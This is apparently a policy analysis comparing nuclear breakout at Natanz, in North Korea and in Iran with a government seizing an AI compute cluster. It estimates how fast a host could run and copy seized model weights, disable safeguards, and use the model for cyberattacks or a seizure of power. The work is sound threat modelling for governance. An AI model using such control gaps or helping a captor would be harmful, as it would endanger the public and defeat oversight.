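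A rough calculation suggests that the two risks were quite different. Lewis reported a planned capacity of five million kilograms of separative work a year. Cochran calculated that producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 kg of separative work starting from natural uranium, or 1,800 kg starting from uranium enriched to 4%. He assumed that a P1 centrifuge performs 2 kg of separative work a year. Dividing the work required by each plant's capacity gives the following times.

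| Plant | Starting from natural uranium | Starting from 4% uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot plant with 820 P1 centrifuges | About 3.3 years | About 13 months |
| Planned joint plant at full size | About 10 hours | About 3 hours |

These times cover only enrichment and assume that the host has already rearranged the plant. They aren't forecasts, but they indicate that rearranging the plant and getting it to work without foreign help would have to take up almost all of Thomson's "matter of months". If Iranian engineers had prepared for this in advance, it could have taken weeks instead of months.

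A response that took the three months the IAEA's expert group had in mind would come in time if the host needed six months to make the material, but too late if it needed only six weeks. In the six-week case, only a working self-destruct mechanism would stop the host.

### Objections to the self-destruct mechanism

Reliability is a serious difficulty, because the mechanism would have to work in tens of thousands of machines, years after installation, in a building the host controlled. Even a small failure rate could defeat it. If 1% of the centrifuges survived, those 500 machines could perform about 50,000 kg of separative work a year, enough to make weapons-grade uranium for about nine bombs even from natural uranium, though the host would first have to find the surviving machines and connect them. Thomson and Forden wanted only citizens of Urenco's member countries to handle the sensitive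 parts, which would make it harder for the host to tamper with them beforehand. A host that found a way to convert the plant without stopping the machines would not trigger the mechanism.

An honest host could also lose an expensive plant by accident. Thomson and Forden expected few problems in normal operation, because operators usually leave centrifuges running permanently, but a long power cut or an equipment fault could stop them and trigger the mechanism. A less sensitive mechanism would reduce that risk but be easier for a dishonest host to work around. After an accident, the partners might also suspect an attempted seizure, while the host might suspect sabotage.

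It is also unclear whether Iran would have accepted the arrangement. Thomson and Forden expected some Iranians to see the project as a sign of respect and others to resent depending on "neo-imperialists". Iran was apparently open to joint ownership. Davis and Ingram, in *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Written Evidence*, told a British parliamentary inquiry that between 2004 and 2007 Iran had suggested an internationally supervised joint venture on its soil. But accepting machines designed to destroy themselves would have been a larger concession.

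Some critics rejected the whole idea of such a plant. Arms Control Wonk (2014), a nuclear policy blog, quoted the objection that Iran would win the right to enrichment and international support after defying the Security Council, which would set a bad example for other countries.

### Would Iran have seized the plant?

Thomson considered a seizure very serious but unlikely. Iran would have had to break a treaty, take the property of powerful governments and in effect announce that it was building a bomb, and it would then have been open to attack until it had one. A government that wanted nuclear weapons would do better to refuse the plan. Thomson added that no state had ever announced its intentions in this way, and that all had tried to present the world with a finished weapon. Davis and Ingram argued that a seizure would leave no doubt about Iran's intentions and so allow a united response,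 which was impossible while governments disagreed about what Iran wanted.

The argument is fairly convincing for the government that signs the agreement but weaker for later governments, which matter because Thomson intended the plant to be permanent. Even if the first government sincerely accepted joint ownership, the country might face a war or a revolution 20 years later, when the plant had reached full size. The historical record is also limited evidence, since most states that sought nuclear weapons had no large jointly owned enrichment plant to seize.

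Nobody built the plant, but similar proposals followed. Princeton University's *After the Deal* (2015) again recommended multinational ownership of Iran's enrichment programme, because operators can quickly reconfigure enrichment plants. US negotiators reportedly offered Iran a regional enrichment consortium in May 2025. Nephew and Clawson (2025) wrote in *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* that people tend to turn to the idea whenever talks begin to stall. US forces struck Natanz in June 2025, and the site has lost two enrichment plants, according to FDD (2026).

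### Spreading, limiting and disabling

The 1946 and Natanz plans contain three defences against seizure: spreading plants among countries, limiting what each plant holds, and disabling the equipment if the host country takes over.

Spreading plants across countries reduces what a host gains from a seizure, because other countries can respond by seizing the plants on their own territory, but it doesn't change B, the time the breach takes. It also increases the number of places where a dangerous plant could be seized. Thomson and Forden wanted as few countries as possible to have enrichment plants, which is hard to reconcile with the balance the 1946 consultants intended. In the case of Natanz, Britain and France already had nuclear weapons, but Iran's neighbours would have had no comparable plant to seize.

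Limiting a plant's stock of enriched uranium or its capacity lengthens B, and the calculation for Natanz suggests that capacity matters much more. Removing all the 4% uranium would add more than two years to the enrichment work at the pilot plant, but only about seven hours at the full-size joint plant. The drawback of limiting capacity is that a plant small enough to be safe may be too small to fuel many reactors. Thomson and Forden wanted their joint plant to supply 20 reactors in Iran and have about half its output left for other countries.

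Disabling the equipment could lengthen B from months to years without any government having to make a decision, so it could help even if the host would otherwise need only days. The mechanism can deter a seizure only if the host knows about it, but the more the host's engineers learn about how it works, the better their chance of defeating it. The engineers would also keep the skills they had gained at the plant. Thomson accepted that Iran would learn how to run a fairly large enrichment plant, but considered this a minor risk compared with seizure.

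## North Korea and Iran: how much warning there was and what it achieved

Nobody built the joint plant at Natanz, so there is no record of how its partners would have responded to a seizure. North Korea and Iran owned their plants outright, but both broke openly with inspectors, and the dates show how long other governments took to respond.

### North Korea expels its inspectors

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to shut down its small reactor at Yongbyon and stop reprocessing used fuel. In exchange it would receive fuel oil and, eventually, two power reactors. About 8,000 used fuel rods stayed in a pond at the site under IAEA seal. They contained an estimated 25–30 kg of plutonium, or at least three significant quantities.

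The agreement collapsed in late 2002. US officials accused North Korea of working secretly on uranium enrichment, and the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. In late December, North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and told the inspectors to leave.

| Date | Event | Time since the order to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2002 | North Korea orders the inspectors out, and the last ones leave four days later | None |
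| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 2 weeks |
| 12 February 2003 | The IAEA Board reports North Korea to the UN Security Council | 7 weeks |
| End of June 2003 | By its own account, North Korea finishes reprocessing the 8,000 rods | 6 months |
| 10 February 2005 | North Korea declares that it has nuclear weapons | 25 months |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea carries out its first nuclear test | 45 months |
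| 14 October 2006 | The Security Council imposes sanctions over the nuclear programme | 45 months |

North Korea claimed that it needed to give only one more day of the treaty's three months' notice, because it had suspended its 1993 notice the day before withdrawal would have taken effect.

Other governments knew about the breach immediately, so the detection time D was close to zero, as it would be after the seizure of a joint plant. But they could no longer monitor the site, and for months they couldn't be sure whether North Korea was reprocessing the fuel. In January 2004, North Korea let Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visit Yongbyon, where he found the spent-fuel pond empty.

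### Why nearly four years of warning didn't prevent the test

The test came long after the best chance to prevent it. While the rods were in the pond, everyone knew where the plutonium was, and the radiation made it hard to move. Once North Korea had separated the plutonium, it could hide a bomb's worth in almost any building. The response window for keeping it from getting bomb material was therefore about six months at most, and probably less, because it would have had enough plutonium for a first bomb before it finished processing the rods. US intelligence also suspected that North Korea had separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs before inspectors first arrived in 1992, in which case it already had the material for a first bomb when the crisis began.

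Six months was still longer than the three months the IAEA's 2005 expert group thought governments needed, but they could not agree on what to do. China supplied much of North Korea's oil and food and feared that heavy pressure would bring down the government on its border. South Korea preferred engagement. The United States did not want to reward the breach with direct negotiations, and it was preparing for its March 2003 invasion of Iraq. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. The Security Council discussed the matter in April, with China and Russia opposed to any penalty, and took no action.

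An attack on Yongbyon might have destroyed the reprocessing plant in time. The Pentagon had drawn up plans for such an attack in 1994. But Seoul, with about ten million people, lies within range of North Korean artillery, and South Korea would have suffered most from any retaliation.

Diplomacy continued after the window had closed, with China hosting six-country talks from August 2003. In September 2005 North Korea pledged to give up its nuclear weapons. The talks soon stalled, partly because of US action against a Macau bank that held about $25 million of North Korean money.

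The Security Council agreed on sanctions only five days after the test, so slow procedures had evidently not caused the earlier delay of almost four years. Its members had disagreed about whether the danger was serious enough to justify acting, and the test changed some minds, above all in Beijing.

The sanctions and the talks that followed had some effect. North Korea shut down Yongbyon in July 2007 and let inspectors return. It expelled them again in April 2009, tested a second bomb the next month, and carried out four more tests by September 2017.

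### How the 2015 deal aimed at a year

When serious negotiations began in 2013, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. US officials estimated its breakout time at two to three months. The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), aimed to lengthen that to about a year.

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, for ten years. For 15 years, Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (about 200 kg of uranium), enriched to at most 3.67%. It shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia before the deal took effect in January 2016. The deal also gave inspectors access to the workshops that made centrifuge parts, to make it hard for Iran to equip a secret plant.

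The effect of these limits follows from the standard formula for separative work. Suppose a plant turns an amount F of feed into an amount P of product and an amount W of waste, in kilograms of uranium. Let f, p and w be the share of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears, so

F = P × (p − w) / (f − w), and W = F − P

The work required, S, in separative work units (one unit is one kilogram of separative work), is

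S = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

V measures how thoroughly the two isotopes have been separated. It is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as either isotope becomes purer. The plant has to supply the difference between the value of what comes out and the value of what goes in.

One significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, makes 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. Starting from natural uranium (0.711%) and leaving 0.3% in the waste, the plant needs 6,062 kg of feed and produces 6,035 kg of waste. The values V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each by its quantity gives

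S = 49 + 34,828 − 29,517 = 5,360 units

A plant that performs 5,000 units a year would need almost 13 months. The deal allowed roughly that capacity, since an IR-1 centrifuge performs a little less than one unit a year.

Now suppose the state already has uranium enriched to 60% and is content to leave 20% in the waste. It needs only 48.6 kg of feed and produces 20.8 kg of waste. The calculation becomes

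S = 48.8 + 17.3 − 3.9 = 62 units

The same plant would finish in four and a half days. The table adds two intermediate stocks.

| Starting material | Left in the waste | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time at 5,000 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 units | 13 months |
| Uranium at 5% | 0.7% | 580 kg | 1,200 units | 3 months |
| Uranium at 20% | 5% | 160 kg | 260 units | 19 days |
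| Uranium at 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 units | 4.5 days |

Without a stock, a state would need 86 times as many centrifuges to produce enough material for its first bomb in four and a half days. So at a plant of this size, the time depends mostly on the stored stock, though capacity mattered more at the far larger joint plant planned for Natanz.

The calculation leaves out the time needed to rearrange the plant and let the gas settle. It also assumes that no machine fails and no uranium sticks to the pipes. Like other breakout estimates, it covers only the time needed to produce enriched uranium gas and excludes the time needed to make a bomb from it.

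The time also depends on the waste level, the percentage of uranium-235 left in the waste. A state short of 60% uranium could extract almost all the uranium-235 by letting the waste fall to 0.3%, but it would then need about 126 separative work units, or nine days. A state with plenty could leave the waste at 50% and finish in three days. Raising the waste level to 0.4% shortens the process for natural uranium, but it still takes about 11 months and the feed required increases to eight tonnes.

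If Iran had fed in all 200 kg of the 3.67% uranium it could keep under the deal and used natural uranium for the rest, the enrichment work would have fallen to about 4,400 units. That would have taken ten and a half months at 5,000 units a year, or again about a year at the IR-1's real performance. If the deal had allowed a larger stock, it would have had to allow fewer centrifuges to keep the same margin.

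### From a year to less than a week

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them openly. It passed the 300 kg limit in July 2019, began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and reached 60% that April.

US officials shortened their estimates as Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could make a bomb's worth of material in about 12 days, compared with about 12 months in 2018. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would probably need less than a week.

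The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, almost 50 times the deal's old limit. This included 6,024.4 kg enriched to up to 5%, 184.1 kg to up to 20% and 440.9 kg to up to 60%. No other treaty member without nuclear weapons had produced and accumulated uranium enriched to 60%.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned that the 60% stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That number follows from the significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 per bomb, since 440.9 kg at 60% contains about 265 kg. If the plant's waste were still enriched to 20%, as in the calculation above, the stock would yield nine. Enriching all of it would take about six weeks even at the deal's 5,000 units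 a year, and by 2025 Iran had much more capacity.

Inspectors could still measure Iran's declared uranium stock, but they were losing track of its centrifuges. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional protocol and ended inspectors' access to the workshops where it made and assembled centrifuges. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other devices that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) concluded that it could never reconstruct a full record of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

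Other governments had about six years of warning between Iran's first breach of the nuclear deal's limits and the war of June 2025. They used the deal's dispute procedure, negotiated in Vienna and passed resolutions at the IAEA, but Iran's stock of enriched uranium continued to grow.

### The strikes and the return of sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because it had failed for years to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. That day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but had to cancel when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The United States struck three sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later.

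The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Reuters). It also ended inspections. The IAEA withdrew its staff for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

Britain, France and Germany then used a provision of the 2015 deal designed for this situation. Any country in the deal could complain to the Security Council that Iran was in serious breach. Unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, they would return. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block their return. The three governments complained on 28 August 2025, and six earlier UN resolutions came back into force a month later.

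Those resolutions require Iran to stop enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work, with the IAEA verifying that it has. But the agency has been unable to verify this, as France, Germany, Britain and the United States acknowledged in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Russia and China dispute that the resolutions are back in force.

For a few months inspections seemed likely to recover. On 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on inspection procedures. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to Grossi's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the Board adopted a resolution asking for reports on the enriched uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

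The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after indirect US–Iranian talks in Geneva that Grossi had attended. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit some nuclear sites again. The United States and Iran reached a memorandum of understanding in June. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says the memorandum ended the war, but the association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026), published a month before that article, still called the war ongoing. There was no nuclear agreement. In November President Donald Trump wrote that the United States didn't need a deal and told Vice President JD Vance, who had helped negotiate the memorandum, to work on domestic matters.

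### Eighteen months without a count

In June 2026 Grossi said that inspections of the enrichment sites would go ahead (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026). On 13 November he reported that inspectors still had no access to any of the bombed sites. Since the February attacks, they had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%.

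Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg before the bombing began, and the other 8 kg is an estimate. By early December 2026, almost 18 months had passed since then. That is far longer than the IAEA's one-month detection goal for highly enriched uranium, and longer than the year US intelligence once thought Iran would need to turn weapons-grade gas into a usable weapon.

This doesn't show that Iran has built a bomb, or even that it can reach the uranium. The IAEA believes that much of the 60% stock was in tunnels at Isfahan, and some of it may lie under rubble. Satellite images have shown regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance. The agency first raised this with Iran in February 2026 and did so again in its November report. The vehicles could be moving uranium, repairing the site or doing something unrelated. Satellite images can't settle the question, but an inspector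 could by counting the containers.

The agency doesn't know exactly where the new plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). No one outside Iran knows how many centrifuges survived in storage. A single cascade of about 170 IR-6 machines, a newer Iranian type, would perform roughly 1,000 units of enrichment work a year. It would need more than five years to make a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material from natural uranium, but only a little over three weeks from the 60% stock. The strikes removed most of Iran's known capacity, so the size and location of the surviving stock now matter even more.

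Iran says normal inspections are impossible while the United States threatens to bomb the same sites again. It has also complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to ensure that nobody misuses what inspectors learn. President Masoud Pezeshkian has offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The four Western governments reply that no technical obstacle prevents a visit and that Iran cannot suspend its legal obligations.

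The IAEA Board was slow to report Iran to the Security Council, as it must after a finding of non-compliance. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement by the same four governments, lists five meetings at which the Board put off the report, each time because members wanted to give Iran another chance: June, September and November 2025, and March and June 2026.

The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, almost 15 months after its finding. The Board had taken only seven weeks to report North Korea in 2003. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto action by the Security Council, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls a response there unlikely. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi addressed the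 Council in October and asked Iran for immediate access. Inspectors were still waiting for that access five weeks later.

### What the warning achieved

Warning seems to have worked in Iran, at least for a time. An Iranian opposition group revealed the Natanz plant in August 2002, before it had begun to operate. The IAEA investigated, its Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the Council passed six resolutions by 2010. US and European sanctions on oil and banking increased the pressure. The 2015 deal then lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Without early warning, Iran's programme would have been much more advanced by the time governments began negotiating, if they had negotiated at all.

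The strikes also relied on knowledge of the programme, including which buildings mattered. Iran had declared its three main enrichment plants to the IAEA, which regularly published what they were producing. Trump still defends the bombing as the only long-term answer. Supporters of the strikes can point out that Iran had come within a week of having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb despite years of reports and resolutions, and that the three plants no longer work.

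Inspectors knew how much 60% enriched uranium Iran had in June 2025, but they have not known since the bombing. The attack lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich uranium at its known plants but made work elsewhere much harder to detect. It also gave Iran a reason to think that inspectors' information could be used to choose targets. The Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026) finds that debate about building a weapon is growing in Tehran, and that nobody can say how quickly Iran could build one.

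On a sceptical reading, warning achieves little when governments have not agreed what they will do with it. North Korea is the clearest example, and Iran between 2019 and 2025 is another. In both cases the breach was public, but the main powers disagreed about who was to blame and how much a response mattered to them. The United States had done the most to negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and was the first to leave it, which made a united response even harder.

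The sceptics are right about most of the period after 2018, but the 2015 deal is an exception. Governments reached it 13 years after the discovery of Natanz, and they had that long only because Iran began with no working enrichment plant and no stock of enriched uranium. By 2023, diplomats would have had only 12 days to respond before Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Iran still didn't make any, and in March 2025 US intelligence judged that it was not building a bomb. Since no diplomatic response could have arrived in 12 days, Iran must have held back for other reasons, perhaps because it feared an attack or valued the option of building a weapon more than the weapon itself.

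The automatic return of sanctions was the most promising attempt to shorten the response. Negotiators had agreed on the penalty ten years in advance and made sure no veto could block it, and the sanctions returned on schedule once the three European governments complained. But those governments waited six years after the first breach to use the procedure, and its 30 days were far longer than the few days Iran would have needed to enrich enough of its 60% stock for a first bomb.

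## Seizing a cluster that already holds a capable model

By 2025 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within days, because it had already done most of the enrichment work. A host that seizes an AI cluster with a finished model in storage is even further along, because the model needs no more work. The time to misuse therefore depends on how soon the host can run the model and how long it then takes to cause serious harm.

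### What the host needs

The host needs working machines, electricity, weights it can read, and people who know how to run the system. A cluster that is serving customers on the day of the takeover has all of these. If enough of the staff stay, the host may only have to give the model different tasks, which could take minutes. If something is missing, the delay depends on what it is. The times in the table are rough estimates, except for the download time, which is calculated from the file size.

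| Requirement | Time to secure it if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Working machines | Hours or days to repair or reconnect some of them; months to replace a whole cluster |
| Electricity | Hours for a few copies of the model; months for the whole cluster |
| Readable weights | Under an hour to download a freely available model; perhaps never for encrypted weights without the keys |
| Competent staff | Hours if the host's own engineers already work there; days or weeks to bring in others |

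Running one copy of a model takes few chips. Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download, runs on 8 to 32, depending on the type of chip. To stop the host from running even one copy, the partners would have to disable more than 99.9% of a 100,000-chip cluster. If 1% of the chips survived, the host could run between 31 and 125 copies, provided those chips were close enough together to exchange data quickly. The self-destruct mechanism proposed for Natanz had a similar weakness, since 1% of the centrifuges could still have made enough uranium for several bombs a year.

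The same is true of electricity. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimates that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 150 megawatts. At that rate, a copy of Kimi K3 running on 32 H100s draws about 48 kilowatts, which a diesel generator can supply. The partners would also struggle to cut the power from abroad, because the grid is on the host's territory.

The weights are the hardest of the four to replace. Machines have to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so a host that seizes the cluster while the model is running may be able to read them even if the stored file is encrypted, unless the hardware is designed to prevent this. If the model is not running and the host can decrypt it only with its partners' consent (an arrangement known as divided keys), the host may have to do without it.

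It could then download another model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that freely downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in its internal tests. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but AISI cautioned against using this to predict whether downloadable models would match the jumps that followed.

Even a model that is some months behind can be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, another downloadable model, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Locking the weights therefore denies the host only what the partners' model can do beyond the best downloadable model. That difference may be large if the partners have built the world's most advanced model, which is the situation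 Forethought's proposal addresses.

Staff matter less than they do at an enrichment plant. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a popular program for running AI models, gives a single command that starts Kimi K3 on eight chips. The program's settings allow one hour for start-up before timing out, and vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a collection of tested configurations, allows two hours for some hardware. Start-up can still fail. In one configuration, leaving a setting at its default value makes some machines run out of memory while the others hang. An experienced engineer would probably solve such problems in hours, and a newcomer might need days. A company's private model has no public manual, but the software that runs it would normally be on the cluster too.

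### How many copies 100,000 chips could run

The number of copies a cluster can run depends mainly on memory, because the chips running a copy have to hold all of its weights between them. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, measured the Kimi K3 weights at 1,561 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 could barely hold the weights, but the model also needs room for the text it is working on. Hyperstack used 32 H100s. Newer chips have more memory, and vLLM gives a minimum of 8 chips for Nvidia's B300 and 16 for its B200.

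The leading US companies don't publish the size of their models, so Kimi K3 stands in for them here. Dividing 100,000 chips by the number of chips per copy gives the following numbers of copies.

| Chip type | Chips per copy | Copies on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32 | 3,125 |
| B200 | 16 | 6,250 |
| B300 | 8 | 12,500 |

Each copy can also work on several tasks at once. vLLM lists a 16-chip configuration, using a close relative of the B200, that its developers tested with up to 56 simultaneous sessions. At that number, 6,250 copies could run 350,000 sessions. More sessions make each one slower, so the host would have to choose between faster sessions and more of them. With one session per copy, Kimi K3 produces about 111 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on eight chips, and about three times as many when a smaller model drafts text ahead of it.

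In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, estimated how many human workers OpenAI's models could match on tasks the models were able to do. OpenAI then had chips equivalent to about 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for roughly 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI converted tokens into workers in two ways. A person thinking in words for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so the chips would match 80 million workers. But on software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a day, which would reduce the number to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

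For 100,000 H100s, the central estimate scales down to about 1.5 million workers, with an interval from about 80,000 to 60 million. An older method, which divides the chips' computing power by an estimate of the brain's, gives only about 20,000. The host would gain a large workforce of some kind, but nobody can say how large to within a factor of ten. Epoch AI also stressed that the workers in its estimate could not replace the same number of employees, because models still could not do many of the tasks in most jobs.

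The value of such a workforce depends on how much computing power other countries have. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents on the most capable current models. If most of those chips are outside the host's control, its opponents can run far more copies for defence. But Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. If the US were the host, its partners would have much less computing power to respond with.

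### Copying the weights

A host that can read the weights can also copy them. The time this takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, and a 10-gigabit link carries 10 billion bits a second, so

16,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

Kimi K3 would take 21 minutes. A 100-gigabit link would carry the two terabytes in less than three minutes, and a 1-gigabit link would need about four and a half hours. Real transfers are somewhat slower, because links rarely reach their full speed. A deliberately slow connection is useful against a remote thief, but it would hardly hinder a host with people in the building, who could copy two terabytes onto a portable drive.

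Once a copy of the model has left the building, retaking the building no longer undoes the loss. Renting 32 H100s from Hyperstack costs $64 an hour, so anyone with a readable copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 could run it around the clock for about $1,500 a day. The host could keep several copies in different places or give one to an ally.

Moving uranium does not create more of it. If the partners recovered a seized stock from an enrichment plant, they could weigh it and check the records to find out how much was missing. A host that had used 49 kg of 60% uranium for a bomb would have 49 kg less for the next one. No comparable check exists for a model file, which the host can use as often as it likes and return undamaged. Governments can lose track of uranium too, as Iran's 60% stock has shown, but however often Iran has moved that stock, it cannot have grown beyond 440.9 kg without further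 enrichment.

Retaking the building would still deprive the host of the chips there. The host could then run only as many copies of the model as it had chips for elsewhere, rather than thousands, and a government under sanctions might find it hard to rent or buy chips in large numbers. The partners would have perhaps half an hour before the host finished copying the model out of the building, but much longer to stop the host from using it on a large scale.

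### What a current model can do in a day

The best evidence on speed comes from computer security. A cyber range is a simulated network that testers can safely let a model attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest range, without human help, in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

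The range, called Zero Energy, represents a well-protected company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with a security firm, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path for the models to find.

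| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost | Fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | 5 hours 18 minutes, about $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 | Not reported |

A host with GPT-6.2 Astra could expect to be inside a network of this kind about 17 hours after taking control of the cluster, including up to two hours for start-up. The shortest conversion time the IAEA assumes for nuclear material is 7 to 10 days, roughly 10 to 14 times as long.

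The test conditions made the task easier in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Real defenders might notice an intruder within the first few hours and shut it out. They would also be more alert than usual, because the seizure of a major cluster would be in the news the same day. All 12 runs attacked the same network, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do against others.

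AISI also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with attacks. This makes the result less relevant to members of the public, who can only use the models with safeguards on, but a host with the weights is in much the same position as the testers. Some safeguards are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, and the host can leave them off. Others are trained into the model, and removing them requires altering the weights.

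Real products are harder to attack than the range suggests. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, where the model had to find flaws that nobody had planted. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "elite". GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% to 17% in each of the first three categories.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI has given GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI considers its results consistent with it. Irregular's results are also compatible with the rating, because an attacker rarely needs to defeat the best-defended target.

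According to Digital Today, AISI found in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how an unfamiliar program functioned. A human expert could spend about 12 hours on the same task, or about 70 times as long.

The seized cluster could also make many attempts at once. Renting 100,000 H100s at Hyperstack's rate of $2 per chip per hour would cost $4.8 million a day, enough to pay for more than 28,000 runs at $168 each. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because OpenAI's prices may differ from what its models cost to run. But the host would probably run out of worthwhile targets, or of people to decide what to do with each network, well before it ran out of computing power.

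These abilities are also very recent. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a much easier range, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. The 2015 deal with Iran could set limits for ten years because centrifuges improve slowly and inspectors knew which types Iran had. An agreement about AI clusters based on a similar estimate from April would have been out of date by November.

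### From a running model to serious harm

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, suggested in a 2025 essay that AI breakout might take hours or less, referring only to a single important change. Elsewhere in the essay, he mentions that a company might disable a critical safety feature because it was slowing down automated AI research. Someone can disable such a feature in a moment, and an inspector would find the change very hard to see.

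His caveat that the most dangerous activities might take months or more could also be right, because the harm takes longer than the change, just as a usable bomb takes longer than nuclear breakout.

How much longer depends on what the host wants to do. The IAEA assumes that a state has prepared everything except the nuclear material. The same assumption is useful here, since a government planning to seize a cluster would probably also prepare to use it. The times below are guesses based on the steps involved, and only the first draws on any test results.

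| Use | What the host needs outside the cluster | If it has prepared | If it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Targets, a connection to them, and knowledge of the equipment it wants to damage | Hours to days | Days to weeks |
| Surveillance | Messages, recordings or other data, and police to act on the results | Days | Months or years |
| Weapons work | Laboratories or factories, materials and testing | Months | Years |
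| Seizure of political power | Soldiers, police and officials who obey | Days to weeks | Months, or never |

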